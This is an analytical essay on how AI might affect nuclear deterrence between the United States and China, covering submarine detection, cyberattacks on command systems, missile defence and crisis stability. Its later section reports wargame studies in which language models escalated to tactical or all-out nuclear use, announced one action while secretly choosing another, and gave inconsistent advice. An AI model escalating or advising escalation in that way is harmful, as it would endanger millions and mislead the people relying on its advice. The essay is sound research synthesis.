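Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly listen for submarines. But designers work hard to make submarines quiet, and the ocean is noisy and getting noisier as commercial shipping increases. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

AI could pick a submarine's faint sounds out of the noise and combine them with other clues, such as small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field or the slight wake it leaves on the surface. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined AI alongside quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals offered a real improvement, and that this improvement was incremental. He saw no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines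 that can survive today.

Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, takes the opposite view and writes that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines large constellations of satellites that use radar to detect wakes and lasers to detect the submarines themselves. But he acknowledges that the wakes show up only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather. He thinks only underwater drones could follow submarines consistently, and today's drones struggle to operate on their own. Sanchez's conclusion seems safer for the next few years, because even Pimpale's argument depends on machines that nobody has built.

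The Cold War is a warning against too much confidence, however. Lieber and Press say the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the American advantage was real but says it never came close to allowing a disarming first strike, because the Soviet Union had plenty of other weapons.

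China has only six missile submarines, and a small fleet is easier to destroy completely. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each target (*q* = 0.9), the chance of destroying all six submarines is 53 percent, whereas the chance of destroying 100 launchers is about 0.003 percent. It is also unclear whether Sanchez counts China's submarines among those that are survivable today. China's best protection may be geography. Clark reports in *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More* that China already operates sonar arrays in the East and South China Seas. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the sensors and drones that threaten missile submarines can also protect them. China can surround its submarines with both if they stay near home.

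China would find it much harder to disarm the American submarine fleet. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed just one would have lost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, adds that an attacker who knew only roughly where the submarines were would have to bombard large areas of ocean with nuclear warheads, which would be especially difficult for a country with an arsenal as small as China's. Clark thinks that China's recent announcements of new ways to hunt submarines are "probably more hype than hardware".

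### Attacking command and communications

AI's effect on nuclear command, control and communications is the hardest to judge from outside, because governments keep these systems very secret. Even the size of the American network is uncertain. Lalwani says it has more than 150 systems, while the Modern War Institute at West Point says more than 250. They may be counting different things.

AI can do little against the physical parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and even if an attacker found them, their occupants would probably survive a nuclear explosion directly overhead. NC3 software is more vulnerable, because AI could find flaws in a rival's networks and help an attacker disable early warning or interrupt orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect NC3. Pimpale, who is much more worried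 about deterrence in general, thinks that nobody is likely to hack launch-on-warning systems outright. But he points to the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software vulnerabilities, and he expects attackers to use such skill to confuse or delay the defender, or to make it doubt its own sensors.

A cyberattack destroys no warheads, and the defender can eventually repair its networks. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and concludes that the attacker would have to follow up quickly with physical attacks or by overthrowing the government. At best, then, hacking gives the attacker more time to search for trucks and submarines.

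Some countries have also arranged for retaliation if their leaders can't order it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if the leadership appeared to be dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

Defenders can cut their nuclear networks off from all others (air-gapping) and use secret codes printed on paper. Malware can still cross an air gap, as Stuxnet did before it damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. But an attacker who stays inside a network for months risks discovery, and the defender might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Because of that risk, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real network and must build a model of it from whatever its spies have learned.

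AI will also help defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. This is little reassurance, because AI is already good at finding such flaws. A defender would also see no sign that a rival had found a way in, though it could see a fleet of new satellites.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence can make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose that, in the example above, each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker's defences can reliably stop three. The chance that no missile gets through rises from 0.6 percent to 26 percent when *q* is 0.95, and from 37 percent to 98 percent when *q* is 0.99. China therefore has reason to worry about even modest American defences, because defences that would be useless against a full attack could be very effective against the few missiles that survive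 a first strike.

The defender in this case has less than half an hour to detect the missiles, predict their paths and hit them while they travel at around 20 times the speed of sound. American defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile, Lalwani says, but would do much worse against a barrage. The attacker can add cheap decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. AI could help to tell decoys from warheads, predict the missiles' paths faster and design lighter interceptors. But the software must learn from data about the decoys, and an adversary can hide its best decoys or stage misleading missile tests.

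The United States is nonetheless planning a missile shield called Golden Dome. According to Pimpale, it would put interceptors in orbit, as the Brilliant Pebbles programme was meant to do in the 1980s before it was cancelled because of its cost. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing spending perhaps $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. He gave no source for the figure, so it is a rough indication at most. China's arsenal is much closer than Russia's to the size of North Korea's, and would be even closer if a first strike had already destroyed most of it.

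Fearon thinks that perfect missile defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Missiles can manoeuvre unpredictably, or travel partway around the Earth in orbit and arrive from an unexpected direction. He argues that even if AI produced a perfect Golden Dome, a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. A world of hidden bombs would be horrible, but each side could still destroy the other's cities.

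### Would AI make all this affordable?

Pimpale's main argument is that countries have been unable to disarm each other because the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors would cost too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors will run out of money first. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging country still pays $1 million per missile, that country cannot keep up by building more silos and trucks, because its rival can overcome each one for less than it cost.

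This argument is better than most because it doesn't require AI to see through seawater or break the laws of physics. It does require military hardware to become about ten times cheaper, and Pimpale's own figures make this look difficult. In the accounts he examines of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on making and launching the rockets, including materials and physical labour. If AI did all of the first two kinds of work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

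Pimpale replies that much of the cost of manufacturing also comes from mental work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about such components, and defence companies spend a lot on paperwork that AI could do. But a star tracker is an unusually favourable example, and the cost of fuel, metal and test flights will not fall just because engineers are cheap.

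Projects of this size are also hard to hide. A rival would see tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond. It would not have to match every interceptor with a missile, because a decoy costs far less than a missile and a smuggled bomb avoids the interceptors. The cost-exchange argument is strongest if the lagging country keeps buying the weapons that its rival has learned to defeat.

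Pimpale also argues that accuracy could weaken the moral barrier to a first strike. Very accurate missiles can destroy silos with small warheads that produce little fallout, and he estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Lieber and Press had already noted that attackers could sometimes use low-yield or even conventional weapons. A lower death toll makes it easier to imagine a leader ordering a first strike, but it doesn't improve the odds of destroying every launcher.

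Lieber and Press believe that deterrence can still work for strong countries, which can protect their arsenals, but that weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle to protect theirs. They also want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons, so they are arguing for a policy as well as describing a trend. China falls between the two groups because its arsenal is small for now, but it has the money and industry to protect it. Much of what it has built in recent years looks like an attempt to join the stronger group.

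### Why confidence is hard to get

Fearon argues against a disarming strike mainly on the ground that an attacker could not know beforehand whether it would work. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work correctly at the same moment, on the first attempt. Operators of an air traffic control system, which is also very complicated, can test it and learn from its daily failures, but nobody can test an attack on all of China's nuclear forces. The attacker would have to rely on simulations instead, and if an AI-produced simulation showed a 99 percent chance of success, nobody could check the figure. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Most presidents would presumably ask how the advisers knew this, and the advisers would have no good answer.

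Fearon adds that a defender can deliberately make itself unpredictable. If a general privately tosses a coin to decide where to send a launcher, no AI, however intelligent, can know the destination until the order goes out, because the information does not yet exist. AI might still see the launcher afterwards, so the defender also needs netting and decoys.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a more ambitious argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon reports it, results in theoretical computer science show that no computer, however good, could solve sensor fusion well enough for a disarming first strike. Sensor fusion means combining reports from many sensors into one picture. If a satellite, a drone and a ground sensor each detect ten moving objects, the software must work out which reports belong to the same object. There are about 3.6 million ways to match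 two lists of ten, a third list multiplies that by another 3.6 million, and each decoy makes the lists longer. Computers can match two lists quickly with clever methods, but for three or more nobody knows a method that is always both exact and fast.

This shows that the problem is hard in the worst case, but the cases an attacker actually faces may be easier. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument and says he is not sure he would go that far. Fearon reports a weaker version, in which Geist argues only that the problem "may be computationally intractable". An attacker might also need only a good approximate answer, which software can often find for problems it could never solve exactly. But 99 percent accuracy against each launcher gives only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. The approximation would have to be extraordinarily good, even while the opponent tries to prevent it from working.

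Geist's other argument seems stronger. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine", which helps armies deceive more than it helps them see. The Modern War Institute gives examples, such as fake images in a satellite feed or underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Creating doubt is enough to deter an attacker who must be right about nearly everything to disarm an opponent. Geist writes that it is "far from obvious" what the consequences of so much deception would be, and he does not assume that the world would be safe.

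Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against a force that does not adapt. He expects the threatened country to adapt, though this would cost money and create new dangers, such as accidents with missiles kept on higher alert. His conclusion covers only "well-postured" nuclear forces, meaning forces arranged to survive an attack. America's forces clearly qualify. China's probably would in a crisis, with its launchers dispersed and loaded, but whether they qualify on an ordinary day is much less certain. Because a first strike cannot be tested, the defender also cannot prove that its weapons would survive one, and a government may act on the fear that they would not, even if that fear is mistaken.

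### What if superintelligence changes the rules?

All of these arguments are based on what people now know about sensors, missiles and software. A superintelligence might invent methods that nobody has thought of, just as nobody in 1900 could have listed the uses of radar. The Modern War Institute accepts that a superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overcomes cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems, but it expects AI to speed up the contest between hiders and finders without ending it.

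Fearon replies that such arguments soon become "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. When someone suggests that AGI could break into a country's NC3, he answers that the country can air-gap it. The next suggestion is that AGI could brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in a world where AGI could do it. If AI can do anything physics allows, he argues, no precaution can work and no policy is better than another, except perhaps destroying all AI research everywhere at once. He adds that racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with those powers.

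Geist proposes asking instead what no intelligence could do, such as travel faster than light, know the result of a coin toss without information about the coin, or predict the details of a war years ahead. He and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon tried to identify such limits in a 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, drawing on physics and computational complexity theory. Some of these limits are less helpful than they sound. For example, an attacker does not have to predict a war in detail if it can see every truck as the war begins.

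Fearon's reply is right about policy. A fear that no evidence could reduce also can't guide what a government should build. But our inability to analyse an unforeseen method doesn't show that it is impossible. It is reasonable to give such a breakthrough a small probability and to look for versions of it specific enough to examine.

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side new abilities faster than the other can adapt. If AI improved from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, a country might have no time to build decoys or disperse its launchers. The danger is greatest when rivals can't see the progress. For example, better software for reading images a country already collects would change nothing a rival could photograph, so the rival might not know it had to respond. Even then, armed forces would have to test the software, write plans around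 it and persuade a leader to risk the country's cities on a system that was a few weeks old.

Countries can prepare for such a breakthrough without knowing what it will be. Decoys, faster missile trucks, warheads kept in more than one kind of place, and several independent ways of sending orders would help against many methods of attack, including some not yet invented. They would not help against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but neither would a larger arsenal or a faster AI programme.

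## How could fear for nuclear forces push a crisis towards nuclear use?

A government that thinks its nuclear weapons would not survive an attack may take dangerous steps, such as loading warheads onto missiles, moving launchers out of their garrisons or preparing to launch on warning. In a crisis, its opponent will see some of this and wonder whether an attack is coming. This could happen even if AI never makes a disarming strike possible. It is enough for one side to believe that AI might, or to suspect that the other side believes it.

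### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He gave the example of a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

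A simple calculation shows when such fear could lead to a strike. Suppose a leader believes there is a probability *p* that the opponent will attack if the leader waits. Let *F* be the cost of striking first, which is mostly the damage from retaliation, and let *S* be the cost of being struck first. Striking costs *F* for certain. Waiting costs *S* if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected cost is *p* × *S*. Striking looks cheaper when

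*p* > *F* / *S*.

If *F* is 50 and *S* is 100, the threshold is 50 percent. Suppose AI raises *S* to 200, perhaps because a surprise attack could destroy the country's ability to retaliate and leave it at the attacker's mercy. The threshold falls to 25 percent. A leader who put the chance of attack at 30 percent would now strike instead of waiting, even though the opponent's intentions are the same.

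Under mutual vulnerability, striking first reduces a country's losses very little, so the loss from striking first (*F*) might be 95 when the loss from being struck first (*S*) is 100. A leader would then have to be more than 95 percent sure of being attacked for striking first to reduce the expected loss.

Fear that a rival is frightened enough to attack can push a country to strike first. Suppose country A will strike if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that country B will attack. A sees a 10 percent chance that B wants war, which is not enough to make A strike. But A also thinks that if B does not want war, there is a 20 percent chance that B is frightened enough of A to attack anyway. That fear adds 18 percentage points (20 percent of the remaining 90), which is most of the 28 percent total, and A strikes.

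This calculation leaves out most of what would matter to a real leader. Striking first turns a possible nuclear war into a certain one, and many leaders would refuse to do that whatever the threshold. They could also move their launchers, call the other capital or offer a concession. Their actions in the crisis affect how frightened the opponent is, so they partly control *p*. Nobody can put reliable numbers on *p*, *F* or *S*, so two advisers could use the same formula and give opposite advice.

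Fear for nuclear forces would affect China and the United States differently. China could not destroy America's submarines at sea, so striking first would do little to protect it from retaliation, and its threshold for a first strike stays high however frightened its leaders are. The American threshold could fall if American leaders came to believe they could disarm China by striking first, even if such a strike might not work, and Chinese leaders know this. China is more likely to respond to fear by dispersing its missiles and preparing to launch on warning of an attack. The main danger is then that China launches in response to a false alarm, which is much more likely than a calculated first strike.

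### What Chinese experts fear and what they doubt

Chinese experts disagree about how much AI threatens China's nuclear forces. Alex Lewis Richter surveyed their writing in 2025 for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, and found them especially wary of cyberattacks. In 2021 analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote that AI could paralyse nuclear weapons systems so quickly that countries would be under more pressure to use them in a crisis. The victim would have little time to identify the attacker, and even less if it planned to launch on warning. Other Chinese experts cite American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear programme under George W. Bush and Barack Obama as a sign of what China might face.

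The two governments' record in cyberspace adds to this fear. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that each frequently accuses the other of hacking. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's national time service since 2022. If Chinese operators found an intruder in a nuclear network during a crisis, they would probably not assume it was only gathering information.

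The threat from drone swarms is more disputed. A 2021 article in the PLA's official newspaper warned that swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Sceptics reply that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy reinforced silos, have shorter ranges than ballistic missiles, and would struggle to reach launchers in mountain caves. The sceptics seem to be right about the missiles, but the article also listed early-warning systems and NC3 as targets, and radars and antennas are much easier to damage than silos.

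Chinese writers see technology for tracking submarines as an opportunity as well as a threat. Some suggest that China could build large numbers of cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow waters that American missile submarines pass through and follow the submarines from there. A scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations points out that China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers and that they perform worse, so the same technology might hurt China more. Others doubt that anyone could deploy enough drones to cover the necessary area.

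Some Chinese experts think AI could make deterrence more stable. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which argued that better reconnaissance could give mutually distrustful governments more credible information about each other's actions. In the calculation above, this would lower *p* when the opponent is not preparing an attack. The Tsinghua report also argued that a country could answer the threat from AI with familiar measures, such as tougher silos.

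Jiang reports that experts disagree about who gains from AI, and that some believe it favours the attacker so strongly that whoever strikes first wins. Leaders who accepted that would have a very low threshold for attack. Jiang asks whether both sides could accept this view, and reports another, that a policy of no first use reduces the time pressure and makes NC3 simpler. This argument for no first use is sound for a country that will fire only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, because it does not have to decide within minutes. It is much weaker for a country that plans to launch on warning, as the Pentagon believes China is preparing to do.

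These writings show which dangers Chinese specialists take seriously, but they are a poor guide to government plans. Many predate the current generation of AI, and Richter warns that Beijing's secrecy about its nuclear forces limits what anyone can predict from the writings.

### Why is China building more nuclear weapons?

If Chinese leaders shared these fears, they would have an obvious reason to build a larger arsenal. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, gives a similar explanation. After China acquired long-range missiles in the 1980s, it kept so few that they might not have survived an attack. It protected them by keeping their number secret, so that an attacker could not be confident of destroying them all. As American sensors improved, secrecy was no longer enough, so China developed mobile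 missiles and put others on submarines.

According to the same essay, Chinese experts worry most about American missile defence, because a few interceptors might stop whatever Chinese missiles survived an American first strike. The Golden Dome plan has increased their alarm. One Chinese analyst called it the first American missile defence publicly aimed at rivals of similar strength. The essay concludes that China has to strengthen its deterrent because Washington will not accept mutual vulnerability.

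Tong Zhao (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, accepts that such worries have influenced Chinese planning but doubts that they are the main cause of the build-up. He points out that American capabilities have improved gradually and fairly openly. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Ronald Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Gradual improvements therefore do not easily explain why China later built three large silo fields at once.

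Zhao also thinks silos are a poor answer to missile defence, because missiles that manoeuvre or arrive from unexpected directions would be more cost-effective. Russia, which also worries about missile defence, chose to develop new delivery systems. This argument is weaker than it looks, because China may have been more worried about losing its missiles on the ground. Zhao himself says large numbers of silos may be particularly helpful against a disarming strike.

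His other evidence is how Chinese experts and officials behaved. Shortly before foreign researchers revealed the silos, senior Chinese specialists were still saying that China's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. Many told Zhao privately that they did not understand the military reason for the build-up. State media claimed that the silos were windmills. Zhao argues that if American weapons were the main reason, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington. That is a fair point, but a government may prefer not to announce that it thinks its deterrent is weak. The specialists may have been surprised only because Xi had stopped consulting them, as Zhao says he had.

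Zhao's own explanation is political. Every Chinese leader since Mao has valued nuclear weapons for the status they bring, and in 2016 Xi called them a "strategic pillar" of China's standing as a great power. Zhao argues that Xi also expects a larger arsenal to persuade the United States to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and coexist with it peacefully. Xi's motives combine insecurity and ambition, and it is unclear how many warheads would satisfy them, because calculating how many missiles would survive an attack cannot determine how many would earn a rival's respect.

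Researchers found the silo fields in satellite images in 2021, four years before the US announced Golden Dome and before AI had become a central issue between the two governments. This supports Zhao on one point, since neither Golden Dome nor AI can have been the original reason for building the silos, though both may be reasons to continue.

The political and technical explanations also overlap more than Zhao's contrast suggests. Zhao argues in *Dangerous Parallax* (2024) that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as an existential threat mainly because overall relations had deteriorated. He expects Beijing to interpret American nuclear improvements in that light, and perhaps to become more convinced that Washington wants the ability to disarm it. In the calculation above, bad relations raise *p*, while new weapons and sensors change *F* and *S*. Chinese leaders would fear the same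 American satellite more if they expected the United States to attack. If Zhao is right, technical promises about AI would do little to reassure Beijing while the rest of the relationship was getting worse.

Whatever China's reason for building the silos, they make launching on warning more attractive to it in a crisis. Launching on warning requires fast, reliable sensors, and China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building.

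### A human decision with AI in it

Both governments say that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but this promise barely covers how that person learns what is happening. AI may select the data that analysts see, judge whether an alarm is real and draft the options before anyone asks the leader for a decision.

How far an alarm can be trusted depends on politics as well as sensors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sensor detects every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose too that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million in peacetime and one in 1,000 in a grave crisis. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real when one sensor gives it and when two sensors with independent errors both give it.

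| | One sensor | Two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.1% | 50% |
| Grave crisis | 50% | 99.9% |

An alarm from a single sensor is almost certainly false in peacetime. In a crisis, the same alarm has about an even chance of being real, only because an attack was already more likely. A leader who overestimates the likelihood of an attack will also trust the alarm too much. A second sensor makes a false warning much less likely, because both sensors would have to be wrong on the same day.

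Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks a firm rule that its satellites and radars must both detect a missile before it fires. Chinese military researchers are working on software that merges data from several sensors into a single assessment, which may make it hard to tell afterwards whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile. If one bad input can make the software report an attack with high confidence, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies.

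Richter and Tom also see signs that the PLA values speed over caution. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing a real attack. More recently, the head of an office at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. This evidence is indirect. China keeps its launch procedures secret and may have a two-sensor rule that journals don't mention. Richter and Tom say that no outsider can be very confident about it. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation, and cite a 2021 article in the PLA's newspaper that used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to warn against doing so.

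AI could also make false alarms less dangerous. Merging data from several sensors reduces the effect of noise in any one of them and keeps the system working if one fails. Several Chinese analysts think AI could separate real warnings from false ones quickly enough to give leaders more time to think. In the example above, if software cut false alarms by a factor of ten without missing any attacks, there would be far fewer occasions for a mistaken launch, and a single sensor's alarm in a crisis would be real about 91 percent of the time.

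It is hard to show that the software is that good. No one has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train the software on missile tests and simulations. A Chinese expert in Richter's survey worries that this shortage of data will make AI unreliable in nuclear systems in particular.

An opponent or a third party may also try to deceive the software. Chinese writers describe two ways to do this. Someone could let a country's intelligence services obtain a fake recording of a foreign leader ordering an attack. Or an adversary who knows what a model is meant to detect could display some activities and hide others so that the model produces a wrong assessment. An analyst might notice that a single photograph looks odd, but would find it much harder to notice a pattern in thousands of images the software has already sorted.

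AI could also influence a decision less obviously, through the options it recommends. Chinese scholars foresee AI suggesting responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. If a president has only a few minutes to choose among three options from an AI, the omission of a fourth may matter more than the wording of the three. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that people may come to carry out a model's suggestions with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to Saalman. That promise covers advice as well as launch orders, but a human who approves an AI's summary without time to check it would still meet the requirement.

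The minutes AI saves give leaders more time to deliberate only if their armed forces leave those minutes free. Armed forces that fear losing their missiles may instead plan to fire sooner, which would leave leaders with no more time than before.

### What language models do in crisis games

Armed forces may use language models to analyse a crisis or draft options, so several researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios, with ten simulations of each combination. In each simulation, one model ran all eight imaginary countries, which interacted for 14 turns. On each turn a country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack.

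Military strength rose with every model tested, even in the scenario that began without conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-3.5 chose them in about 0.2 percent of its actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time. In one case, GPT-3.5 justified a full nuclear attack on a neighbour by citing the threat from the neighbour's new nuclear weapons, the kind of fear Schelling had in mind.

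*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

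At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game's accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack. Threats seldom worked, as models de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after an opponent's nuclear threat or attack. No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, though eight of the available options were concessions or forms of surrender.

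GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. In a scenario about the fear of a first strike, Gemini launched its all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another game of the same scenario, however, Claude de-escalated after recognising that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack.

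Jiang cites Payne's 95 percent figure as a cause of widespread concern about AI in military decisions. The figure is weaker evidence about any single decision than it seems. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose between five levels of escalation in 76 crisis scenarios, which were part of a larger test with about 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers to these scenarios, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

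Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games contained many decisions, about 31 on average. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the studies were designed. Payne's models were playing to win and their earlier moves affected later ones, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked a separate question each time.

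Small changes to the set-up can also change what a model recommends. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of escalating history between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and asked for a single decision in the tenth round. Only the language of the prompt varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of these models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In Jensen and colleagues' own test, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

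These wargames with language models don't predict what governments would do. A model does not fear for its family or country, and it has no generals who might refuse an order. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, and suggest that models may have learned to escalate from scholarship that is mostly about how wars escalate. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so they can't say whether the models are more aggressive than real advisers.

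The experiments are more useful as a warning about the advice a leader might receive. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and in escalation scenarios all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, a model's answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who had only minutes and asked once would see just one of those answers.

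## How does one side's precaution become the other's reason to race?

Fear can shape what two governments build over years of peace, as well as how they act in a crisis. Suppose the United States stops selling advanced chips to China because it worries about the Chinese military. China then pays for a chip industry of its own, which Americans take as proof that they were right to worry. This can continue even if neither government wants a conflict.

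### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to the lack of any authority above states that could protect them from each other. Herz described a "vicious circle" in which a state that fears attack acquires more power, its neighbours feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and no state ever feels safe enough to stop.

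A British army memorandum of 1903 shows this reasoning from inside a government. Its author was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He wrote that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but Britain would at least be no worse off, so he recommended building. He did not consider what would happen if neither country built.

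In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. He thought two things mattered most.

Whether one side's precaution starts a race depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose that 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of attacking forces. If one country adds $100 million of weapons, its rival can restore its safety with $50 million, the first country answers with $25 million, and the additions soon shrink towards zero. If it takes $1.20 to cancel each dollar, the additions go from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million and keep growing.

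The other is whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening anyone, and a state that buys the other kind gives its neighbours warning. Jervis combined the two into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both states may still be able to feel safe |
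| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a defensive advantage. Nobody can stop a nuclear attack, but both sides can have a second-strike capability at once, and protecting one costs much less than trying to overcome it. He thought that missiles on submarines also came close to meeting his other condition, because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. A country could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening its rival's deterrent. Equipment that helped a navy hunt missile submarines did threaten it, and Jervis suggested that a state content with the status quo could do without such equipment.

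Technology has since weakened that distinction, because Lieber and Press estimate that American submarine missiles have become accurate enough to destroy silos. Jervis himself noted that if a navy gives up research on hunting submarines, it cannot be sure that its own are safe.

Leaders' beliefs about the advantage can matter more than the truth. Before the First World War, European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. They armed and mobilised on that belief, which trenches and machine guns then proved wrong.

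### Can anyone tell civilian AI from military AI?

AI does badly on Jervis's second condition. The chips that train a chatbot can also train software to find missile launchers, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which it is training. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors checking how a country used AI would have to see its military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. This would directly address Jervis's second condition, but a government that gains from hiding military work among civilian work would have little reason to join.

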